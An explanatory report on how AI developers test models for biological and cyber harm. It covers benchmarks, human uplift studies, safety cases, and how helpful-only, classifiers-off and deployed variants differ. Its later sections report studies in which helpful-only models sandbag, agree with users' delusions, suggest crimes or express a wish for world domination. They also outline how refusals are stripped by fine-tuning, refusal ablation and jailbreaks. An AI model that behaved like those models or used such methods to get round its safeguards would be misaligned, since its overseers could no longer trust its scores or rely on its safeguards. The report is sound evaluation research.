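# Refusal-trained and helpful-only models in AI capability evaluations: how mismatched variants bias estimates of harm

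## Benchmarks, anchor studies and the safeguards around a model

Companies that build large language models, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to judge whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The version tested often varies. The public version is trained to refuse dangerous requests and often has filters around it, but developers also keep internal versions without some or all of these safeguards. Two tests of "the same model" may therefore have measured different versions, and comparing them can mislead the people who decide whether to release a model. Most of the published evidence concerns biology, followed by cyber security.

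### What a benchmark score stands for

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually mark, provide the cheapest evidence. A benchmark serves as a capability proxy when testers use its score as a stand-in for a model's ability to help cause harm. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to troubleshoot complex virology protocols, often with an image attached. Its questions are meant to test practical knowledge that people can't simply look up. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 59%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

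Benchmark results do not establish that Claude Opus 5 could coach a beginner through growing a virus. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) uses a geography question to show why. Many people cannot name the capital of Laos but would pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both versions test geography, but they yield different evidence. She gives a similar example from biology, where finding errors planted in a published protocol does not show that a model can help a user work out why an experiment failed. Ho and Berg have the same doubt about ProtocolQA, a benchmark built this way, and add that a real attacker could read the correct protocol.

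Written tests also leave out manual laboratory skill, which people mostly learn by doing, and access to the well-equipped laboratory needed to make a virus. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the skill obstacle, since virologists do not rank manual skill far above other bottlenecks, but they grant that existing tests barely cover either obstacle. They therefore treat a low score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but consider a high score ambiguous.

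In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use "validity" to describe how well a score supports a particular claim, and claims that go further beyond the measurement need more evidence. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from a mathematical olympiad. The 75% is a measurement. It gives decent support to the claim that the system would also do well on textbook linear algebra, because olympiad problems draw on related techniques. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the system reasons like a human expert. In their terms, a test has criterion validity if its scores agree with a standard that people already have reason to trust. Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity in which the scores forecast an outcome outside the test. A driving exam would have predictive validity if the people who pass it went on to have fewer accidents.

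A capability proxy should forecast how much a model helps real people attempting difficult, realistic tasks. Benchmarks don't measure this directly, so researchers have to recruit participants and measure it.

### Anchor studies, and why there are so few

An anchor study is an expensive, realistic study that shows what a proxy score means in practice. It usually measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, most often the internet alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees who had never worked in a laboratory tried to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a marker peptide, and mass spectrometry showed whether they had succeeded. Uplift here means a gain in what a novice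 can competently do at the bench, which is a stricter requirement than a gain in knowledge.

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, an organisation that builds biology tests for AI models, ranks the kinds of evidence about biological risk. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, which draw on past bioweapon programmes, expert interviews and forecasting exercises. Next come evaluations run entirely on a computer, from multiple-choice exams to long simulated research tasks, followed by real-world uplift studies. The top tier is AI-enabled incidents and near-misses, but even these might not settle much, because investigators would struggle to prove that the attacker needed the AI.

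The price gap between the middle tiers, benchmarks and uplift studies, explains most of current practice. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on a new model. An uplift study with enough participants to detect an effect costs millions. Testers therefore run benchmarks repeatedly, and SecureBio now maintains a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. It expects researchers to repeat a large uplift study perhaps once a year, and certainly not for every release. SecureBio makes benchmarks and has a stake in defending them, but it concedes that "the linkage between eval performance and harm potential is poorly understood".

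Small studies are affordable, but they make weak anchors. SecureBio calls a weekend experiment with ten friends hardly better than anecdote, and it considers only one uplift study so far large enough, a randomised trial by the group Active Site. The published record was thin as of January 2026. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) tabulated nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one, an OpenAI study with 100 participants across four conditions, made its data public. Newer trials can be just as small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 20 participants and calls its estimates uncertain.

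A middle option is to have people work on benchmark-like problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compares novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. This design captures how people interact with the model but leaves out physical laboratory work.

Even a good anchor study has errors, which can exaggerate or understate uplift. Ho and Berg note that a wet-lab trial will exaggerate uplift if the task is too simple or if the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would have to find. It will understate uplift if participants have weeks where an attacker would have years, or if they care less about succeeding than an attacker would. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* makes the same point about controlled studies. It also warns that tests of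 the model alone can mislead, because much of the work now comes from the exchange between scientist and system.

### From a few studies to a judgement on every new model

A new model may appear within months of an anchor study, long before anyone could repeat the study. The natural response is to learn the relation between benchmark scores and uplift from the models that have both, and then apply it to models that have only the benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues write this down as a regression:

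$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Here $U$ is the uplift measured in a human study, each $BM$ is a model's score on one benchmark, and each coefficient $\beta$ is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. A line or curve like this, which predicts the anchor result from the proxy score, is called a fitted relation. To use the equation, a developer runs the new model on the benchmarks and enters the scores to forecast uplift. If the forecast crosses a threshold fixed beforehand, the developer runs a human trial; otherwise, the developer relies on the benchmarks and runs human trials only as spot checks. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the equation as a first step and do not fit it to data.

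Anchor studies are scarce, which makes a regression fitted to them unreliable. A regression with as many coefficients as studies will pass through every point exactly, so its good fit is no evidence of how well it will predict the next model. With three or four anchors, a single odd study can tilt the whole line. The anchors may also use different scales. A regression compares their uplift estimates directly, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against when some estimates come from written benchmarks and others from laboratory work. The review also warns against extrapolating from a single benchmark or user population.

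Measuring uplift as a ratio also causes problems when baselines are very low or too high. Vaccaro and colleagues define $U$ as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. If unaided people score zero, the ratio is infinite, which they propose treating as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. Ho and Berg looked at an earlier Anthropic trial in which the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement over an internet baseline of 25%. Reaching it would take a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scoring ran past 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range.

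It is also unclear how well a proxy must predict before anyone should rely on it. Vaccaro and colleagues give two different thresholds for the harmless tasks that replace dangerous ones in human trials. In their main text, they say such a task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. In their appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which amounts to about 6% of the variation, so a task could meet either threshold and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

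SecureBio's proposal is less mathematical but requires more detailed data from the anchor study. It calls the benchmarks it seeks "correlates of uplift", after the correlates of protection in vaccine research, which are easily taken immune measurements, such as antibody levels, used to estimate whether a vaccine will protect people. To find correlates of uplift, the organisers of a trial would record in detail how participants used the model, then match their failures and AI-assisted successes to benchmark tasks that require the same ability. If one model helped participants avoid a common mistake in a laboratory method and another did not, the first should also do better on a benchmark question about that method. SecureBio would also check whether the difference in uplift between two models is similar in size to the difference in their scores. A few well-designed uplift studies could then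 anchor a much larger and cheaper programme of benchmark monitoring. This seems the right aim, and more informative than a regression alone when studies are few, because each trial yields many points of comparison instead of one. It still requires the benchmark and the trial to have tested the same model.

Developers already make informal judgements of this sort. Anthropic did not run uplift trials or expert red-teaming (sessions in which specialists try to draw out harmful help) for Claude Opus 5 in chemistry and biology. It relied on automated tests there, reasoning that the model did not exceed the capabilities of the stronger Claude Mythos 5. The two models performed similarly on those tests, with Claude Opus 5 slightly ahead on VCT, 59% to 56%. A small experiment outside the test suite showed a difference. Anthropic had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign on its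 own, aiming for 30 finished designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Claude Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to establish the size of the difference, but they suggest that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ considerably in use.

### Inability arguments and the price of a false all-clear

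Developers use these measurements in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The simplest kind is the inability argument, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define as the claim that a system cannot do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from the control argument, that existing safeguards prevent the harm, and the trustworthiness argument, that the system could do harm but reliably will not.

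*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lays out the steps of an inability argument. A red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, lists the ways people could cause unacceptable outcomes with an unrestricted system. The team then designs tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies either. Next, the developer shows that the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks, and argues that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it were there. The conclusion must hold even if somebody publishes the system and removes every restriction. Safeguards therefore contribute nothing to an inability argument, and a model's refusal to answer a question is no evidence of whether it could answer.

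Goemans and colleagues apply the idea to cyber attacks. Their capability proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. The developer has to show that the model does not lift a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To do this, the developer must know how non-experts and apprentices perform on the exercises unaided, ideally from experiments. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of reliable uplift data weakens the whole case. The argument therefore depends on anchor studies as well as the benchmarks that provide its day-to-day evidence.

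*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on inability and that rising capabilities would eventually force developers to use other arguments. Two years later, that has partly happened. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its model Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and it rests the case for release on safeguards. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help towards known chemical or biological weapons, and applies matching protections. For novel weapons, it still argues that the model falls short. Inability arguments now apply to higher thresholds, where a mistake would do more harm.

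A false all-clear leaves a model that could help kill a great many people without the protections it needs, while a false alarm leads to expense, delay and some irritated customers. SecureBio therefore considers a false all-clear much the worse error. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also object to reporting "no significant difference" as reassurance, because a small study will often find none even when a real difference exists. A claim of safety should instead come with a test showing that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance.

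### The layers between a model and its user

Several safeguards limit how much of what a model has learned is available to a user. Refusal training changes the model itself by teaching it to decline harmful requests in the later stages of training. Models trained this way vary in how reliably they refuse. On a set of OpenAI's cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts written to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

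System instructions are text that a company places ahead of the user's conversation. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on its chat site, claude.ai, than without them on the programming interface that outside developers use. It reported the same benefit on claude.ai for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on how a tester accesses it.

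A safety classifier is a separate filter that screens prompts or outputs and can block them. Anthropic, for example, runs such filters in real time to block help with biological weapons. OpenAI has added classifiers that work on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. OpenAI also looks for misuse offline, which may lead to action against an account later but does not change the answer the user has already received.

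Developers use account checks to determine which of these rules apply to each user. OpenAI makes its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and it gives vetted defenders access to more of Astra's abilities through its Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers.

In principle a developer could switch these layers on and off in many combinations. Three variants cover most of what the evaluation literature describes:

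- The deployed model is the version the public uses, with refusal training and any classifiers active.
- The classifiers-off model is a refusal-trained model that testers run without its external filters, so it can still refuse.
- The helpful-only model is a version that developers trained to follow requests without harmlessness training, or whose harmlessness training they later undid.

A single document can contain results from more than one variant. By default, Anthropic tested the final Claude Opus 5 model with its safeguards. For the automated chemical and biological tests, it also ran a helpful-only version and several training snapshots, and reported the highest score. OpenAI's published exploit-writing results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, which falls somewhere between the deployed model and the other variants.

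A variant mismatch arises when a model's benchmark score and anchor result come from versions with different safeguards. The fitted relation between scores and results then mixes up what models can do with what their safeguards let through, and a developer who trusts it may declare a dangerous model safe.

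## How helpful-only models are made and whether they keep the same abilities

Testers use helpful-only models because refusals hide what a model can do. They assume that the helpful-only version has the same abilities as the deployed model and differs only in how often it refuses. The evidence supports this assumption fairly well for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test, but less well for long, open-ended work. The assumption can also fail when the two versions come from different points in training.

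### Routes to a helpful-only model

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline harmful requests. Developers can save copies, called snapshots, during training, and can keep a separate branch that never receives the harmlessness training. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and described them as models with safeguards and harmlessness training removed. Anthropic may have left the training out or undone it afterwards, and the two methods might produce different models. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic mentions a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training", so some of that training may remain.

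Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from a finished model. The trainer either gives the model compliant answers to imitate or uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for the ones the trainer wants. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was preparing to release with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can train the model further. The OpenAI team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero.

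Refusal ablation requires no training. Researchers compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and use the average difference to identify an internal signal that accompanies refusal. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce that signal. People often call the result an "abliterated" model. Outsiders can use this method only on open-weight models.

A model run with its classifiers off keeps its original weights, so it also keeps its refusal training. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, but it still refused some.

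Jailbreaking also leaves the model's weights unchanged, because the attacker rewrites only the prompt. A prompt that works for one request may fail for the next. A jailbreak can also be "empty", meaning that the model stops refusing but offers nothing of use. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) read their models' answers by hand for this reason in *Base LLMs refuse too*. A low score from a jailbroken model may therefore reflect a poor jailbreak.

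Some commercial releases fall between these categories. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Mythos has looser safeguards but is not a helpful-only model, and Anthropic tested a separate helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, the predecessor to Mythos 5.2.

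When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 for cyber security and Claude Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A benchmark run on Fable could therefore mix the answers of two models. The same article reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% "with safeguards disabled". That phrase could describe either a model with its classifiers off or a helpful-only model. If Opus 5.5 could still refuse, refusals might explain some of the eight-point gap.

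### Base models refuse too

Even a model that never had harmlessness training may refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three small base models and counted the answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harmful content.

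Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 appeared after ChatGPT, and their training text may have included its refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe material from its training text. Neither explanation works well for LLaMA 1, which was trained almost entirely on text written before ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests. Refusal ablation worked on the Qwen and Gemma base models but not on LLaMA 1, which may therefore have no single signal for refusal.

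The exact rates mean little, because small changes to the prompt altered them greatly. In a follow-up check, Pythia, another older base model, refused 13% of the requests under a bare prompt and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. Some of Pythia's answers were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", statements that the model does not understand the task or cannot do it. A tester could easily mistake these for a lack of ability.

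Newer base models can behave similarly. In 2026, researchers taught several open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations. Some of the models then often refused harmful requests, though they hadn't been trained to refuse at that stage. So a developer who makes a helpful-only model by leaving out harmlessness training still has to check whether it complies with harmful requests.

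### Knowledge survives, but answers can get worse

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, is the most direct published comparison of models before and after the removal of refusals. The team tested open-weight Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the number of weights, a rough measure of size) and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by refusal ablation. They also fine-tuned copies on harmless data, because earlier work had found that even this can weaken refusals.

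Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The team also took the model's answer to be whichever of the four answer letters it assigned the highest probability, rather than the text it wrote, so that they got an answer even when the model would have refused.

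To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 open-ended harmful questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and had another language model judge whether each response complied. They did not check whether the answers were correct, since a public answer key would itself have been dangerous. They estimated what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying the two results:

$$E = A \times C$$

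Here $A$ is accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and $C$ is the compliance rate on the harmful ones. The safety gap is $E$ after removing refusals minus $E$ before.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance with harmful biology requests. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of these requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception, complying much more often than the other Llama models even before modification. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern, and in both families the safety gap grew with model size.

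Higher accuracy can produce this growth because it raises $E$ much more when compliance is high. At 95% compliance, an increase in accuracy from 55% to 85% raises $E$ from 0.52 to 0.81. At 5% compliance, the same increase raises $E$ only from 0.03 to 0.04, so a tester who saw only the original models would barely notice that the larger one was much more accurate.

The formula can overstate danger. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so with 95% compliance its $E$ would be 0.24. The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will be too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous questions. The accuracy result is more useful here because it compares each model with its own modified version on the same questions.

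The team also tested written answers by asking each Llama model 100 harmless trivia questions and having Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the responses. Fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, a loss that had not shown up in multiple-choice accuracy. The loss was smaller in larger models. Models with ablated refusals wrote answers nearly as good as the originals'.

Copies fine-tuned on harmless data also lost quality, so much of the damage probably came from brief fine-tuning on a small set of examples rather than from the loss of refusals. A developer with more data and a better training process might avoid it. Wallace and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning, with mild tuning of the training settings, preserved gpt-oss's performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

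The study has the least evidence on the largest Llama model, which is the closest in scale to commercial systems. The toolkit could not modify a model that big, so the team fine-tuned a compressed copy separately and did not try refusal ablation. All the Llama and Qwen models in the study are far weaker than current ones. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) caution in an accompanying summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, that their small datasets may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

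For anchor studies, the loss in writing quality matters more than the stable multiple-choice scores, because participants in a laboratory trial need explanations, corrections and follow-up advice over days or weeks. A poorly fine-tuned helpful-only model could match the original on a multiple-choice benchmark and still give worse advice.

### Training that adds ability

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss after its release, so they removed its refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyber security. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

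The biology version learned to search the web while working on a problem, and it was trained on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with planted errors. It improved substantially on many benchmarks, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. On a benchmark that requires long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still scored below experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that task.

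Cybersecurity performance barely changed. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After training on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. No other technique the team tried added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches, which brief training on hacking problems did not fix.

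The cyber result applies to a 2025 model that lacked the general skills for long attacks. A stronger model might gain more from the same training, or already have most of the relevant skills. The biology result applies more widely because it shows that helpful-only and worst-case versions of the same model can have quite different abilities. In that study, a tester who attributed the whole improvement to removing refusals would have overestimated how much ability refusals hid in the released model.

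OpenAI used these tests in its decision to publish the weights. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cyber security. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Even this worst case had limits, since Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and their software tools as basic. Removing refusals cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned, but they note that an attacker might use further training to add back what OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data, yet gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction.

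Researchers disagree about how much of this extra training an evaluation needs. In the discussion below the post by Kissane and colleagues, one commenter argued that testing a helpful-only model doesn't show everything it can do unless testers also fine-tune it towards an attacker's goal. Another replied that testers need to notice refusals and get around them, but can get around them without fine-tuning by using jailbreaks or a few worked examples in the prompt. The reply seems right about refusals, but the first commenter's argument is stronger where attackers can obtain the weights, because they could do the same fine-tuning.

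### Side effects on behaviour

Removing a model's refusals can also change its other behavior. In 2026, researchers examined five existing helpful-only models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a modified Qwen3 model called Jinx, and a Qwen3.5 model with ablated refusals. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. A benchmark score from either could therefore understate what the model knew, as could a score from the deployed model.

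Removing a model's refusals does not always make its answers honest. The researchers asked Qwen models about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and counted how often they refused or gave the party's line. With reasoning switched on, the ordinary Qwen3.5 model did one or the other in 93.5% of its responses, and gave the party's line in 72.5%. After refusal ablation, it no longer refused, but it gave the party's line in 96.5% of responses. The rates for Claude's helpful-only versions were much lower, between 0% and 6.7%. If a developer had trained a model to give vague or misleading answers about pathogens, refusal ablation might not remove that behaviour either.

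Several of the models also showed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Jinx was the worst. It suggested crimes to users, expressed a wish for world domination and sometimes hallucinated instructions to ignore human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved far less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users more. Most of the five also agreed with users who described delusions. In a laboratory trial, that tendency could harm a novice's work, because the model might accept a mistaken diagnosis of a failed experiment.

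The most troubling result for capability testing concerned sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers gave models arithmetic problems along with information that a high score would interfere with a goal in their instructions. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, although the comparison is imperfect because ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the situation as a test and rejected its premise. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less. The finding gives testers a reason to check whether helpful-only Opus 4.5 hides its knowledge on biology benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the model would do so, because a normal benchmark gives it no such conflicting goal.

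To find the cause, the researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus mathematics problems to preserve general ability. These models showed many of the same faults. Models trained on an equal amount of harmless data in place of the harmful examples showed no comparable misalignment, which suggests that the compliance examples caused the faults, rather than fine-tuning in general.

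They then trained the models on a written description of the character a helpful-only model should have. This reduced the misalignment and made the models express regret less often after complying, but it did not stop them from agreeing with delusional users. One variant, which was also trained on synthetic documents about this character, sandbagged more than before. Helpful-only models can therefore differ considerably depending on how developers make them, even when they all answer nearly every harmful request.

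There may be a trade-off between ablation and fine-tuning. In informal experiments, one researcher found that ablation left a model's other tendencies mostly intact but did not remove every refusal, while fine-tuning achieved fuller compliance but caused some misalignment. This fits the quality results from Dombrowski and colleagues, although their trivia test measured something different. None of these behavioural tests measured skill in biology or hacking, so they show how a helpful-only score could be wrong, but not by how much.

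### Snapshots from different stages of training

A helpful-only model may also differ from the released model because it is an older or newer copy. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots that had received broad safety training, multiple helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. If a helpful-only branch splits off early, it misses whatever the main model learns afterwards, and its score will probably be too low. The score can also be too high, because later training may weaken a particular skill while improving the model overall.

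Early snapshots seem to have been weaker than the released model in some cases and stronger in others. The early snapshot of Claude Opus 5 that struggled with protein design may have been weaker than the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss. They considered its abilities similar to those of the release but warned that their numbers were not exactly comparable with those in the published model card.

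Testing several snapshots and reporting the highest score, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5, guards against relying on a weak copy. It also introduces a small upward bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. If five snapshots have the same ability and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points above the true value on average. This error is acceptable for a safety decision because it makes wrongly judging a model safe less likely. It is more of a problem in a fitted relation, where the highest score might belong to a snapshot that no participant in the anchor study used.

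Anthropic has also checked whether refusals or deliberate underperformance affected its tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's description of the method. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The check is sensible, but pooling the transcripts can hide a problem in one snapshot. For example, if each of the four supplied a quarter of the sample and only the helpful-only snapshot underperformed, in 8% of its transcripts, the overall rate would be 2%.

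### When the score is a bound

A simple equation separates the ways in which a helpful-only score can mislead:

$$H = A + s - d - r$$

$H$ is the helpful-only model's score, and $A$ is the score the released model would get if it answered every question as well as it could. The term $s$ is the snapshot's advantage over the release, which is negative for a weaker snapshot. The term $d$ is the ability lost in removing refusals, which is negative if the training added ability. The term $r$ is the loss from any remaining refusals or deliberate underperformance. The equation does not include random error.

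The helpful-only score is a lower bound on $A$ when $s$ is no larger than $d + r$. This holds if a tester starts from the released model and removes its refusals without teaching it anything new, because $s$ is then zero and any damage or leftover refusals can only reduce the score. The score is an upper bound when the gain from a stronger snapshot or extra training outweighs those losses. If a developer uses a snapshot from another stage and does not measure the difference, the score could be too high or too low, so it can't be treated as either bound.

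A helpful-only score is usually a reasonable upper estimate of what an attacker can achieve with access only to a model's public interface, because the attacker has to get past refusals and filters that the tester has removed. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to represent what an attacker might achieve by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. For cyber security, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time. A helpful-only score would be too low an estimate if the attacker had better tools than the testers, made many more attempts or combined several models.

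If an attacker can obtain a model's weights, they can remove its refusals and then train it further, so a helpful-only score is closer to a lower bound on the capabilities they could reach. An argument that the model is unable to cause harm therefore needs fine-tuning tests as well as a low helpful-only score.

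## What refusals do to a benchmark score

Many published benchmark scores come from deployed models, which refuse some of the questions, so testers have to decide how to mark a refusal. That decision can turn a near-perfect score into a very low one and can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Two ways to mark a refusal

An all-items score counts refusals as wrong answers and divides the number of correct answers by the total number of questions. An answered-only score leaves out refused questions and divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions the model answered.

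There are reasonable arguments both for counting refusals as wrong and for scoring only the questions a model answers. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every non-answer as incorrect so that all models share the same denominator. The novice study of written biosecurity tasks also gave refusals zero. Wang, Xu and colleagues prefer the answered-only score in *BioSecBench-Function*, which tests whether AI systems can interpret biological data. They argue that a model can show its ability only on questions it attempts, and that refusing is sometimes the right response to research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

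An invented example shows how each rule produces a wrong score. A benchmark has 100 harmless questions and 100 hazardous ones. If a model answered them all, it would get 70 of the harmless questions and 50 of the hazardous ones right, so its true score is 60%. Its safeguards stop it from answering 60 of the hazardous questions, and it gets half of the remaining 40 right, for a total of 90 correct answers across the benchmark.

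| Marking rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True score, with no refusals | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Refusals count as wrong | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Refusals dropped | 90 / 140 | 64.3% |

The answered-only score is too high because the model is less accurate on hazardous questions and refused most of them. These questions make up half of the benchmark but only 40 of the 140 questions the model answered.

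The same reasoning works for any benchmark. Let $p$ be the share of questions the model refuses, $A_a$ its accuracy on the questions it answers, and $A_r$ the accuracy it would have had on the refused ones. The true score is

$$T = (1-p)A_a + pA_r$$

The all-items score is $(1-p)A_a$, which is $pA_r$ below the true score, so it is too low whenever the model could have answered any of the refused questions correctly. The answered-only score is $A_a$, and its error is $p(A_a - A_r)$. It is too high if the refused questions are harder for the model than the answered ones, and too low if they are easier. In the example, $p$ is 0.3, the all-items score is 15 points too low, and the answered-only score is 4.3 points too high.

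For a safety decision, misreading the all-items score is more dangerous, because that score makes a model look less capable than it is. The answered-only score is usually closer to the true score, but it may be too high or too low, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. Without information about $A_r$, the true score could be anywhere from the all-items score (if the model would have failed every refused question) to that score plus the refused share (if it would have answered them all correctly). In the example, the range is 45% to 75%.

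### Which questions models refuse

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for Anthropic's Fable 5. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the model refused 222 of 1,273 questions. Its all-items score was 79.7% and its answered-only score was 96.6%. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 almost never refused, and scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. The all-items score alone would suggest that Fable 5 knew less medicine than the older Claude models.

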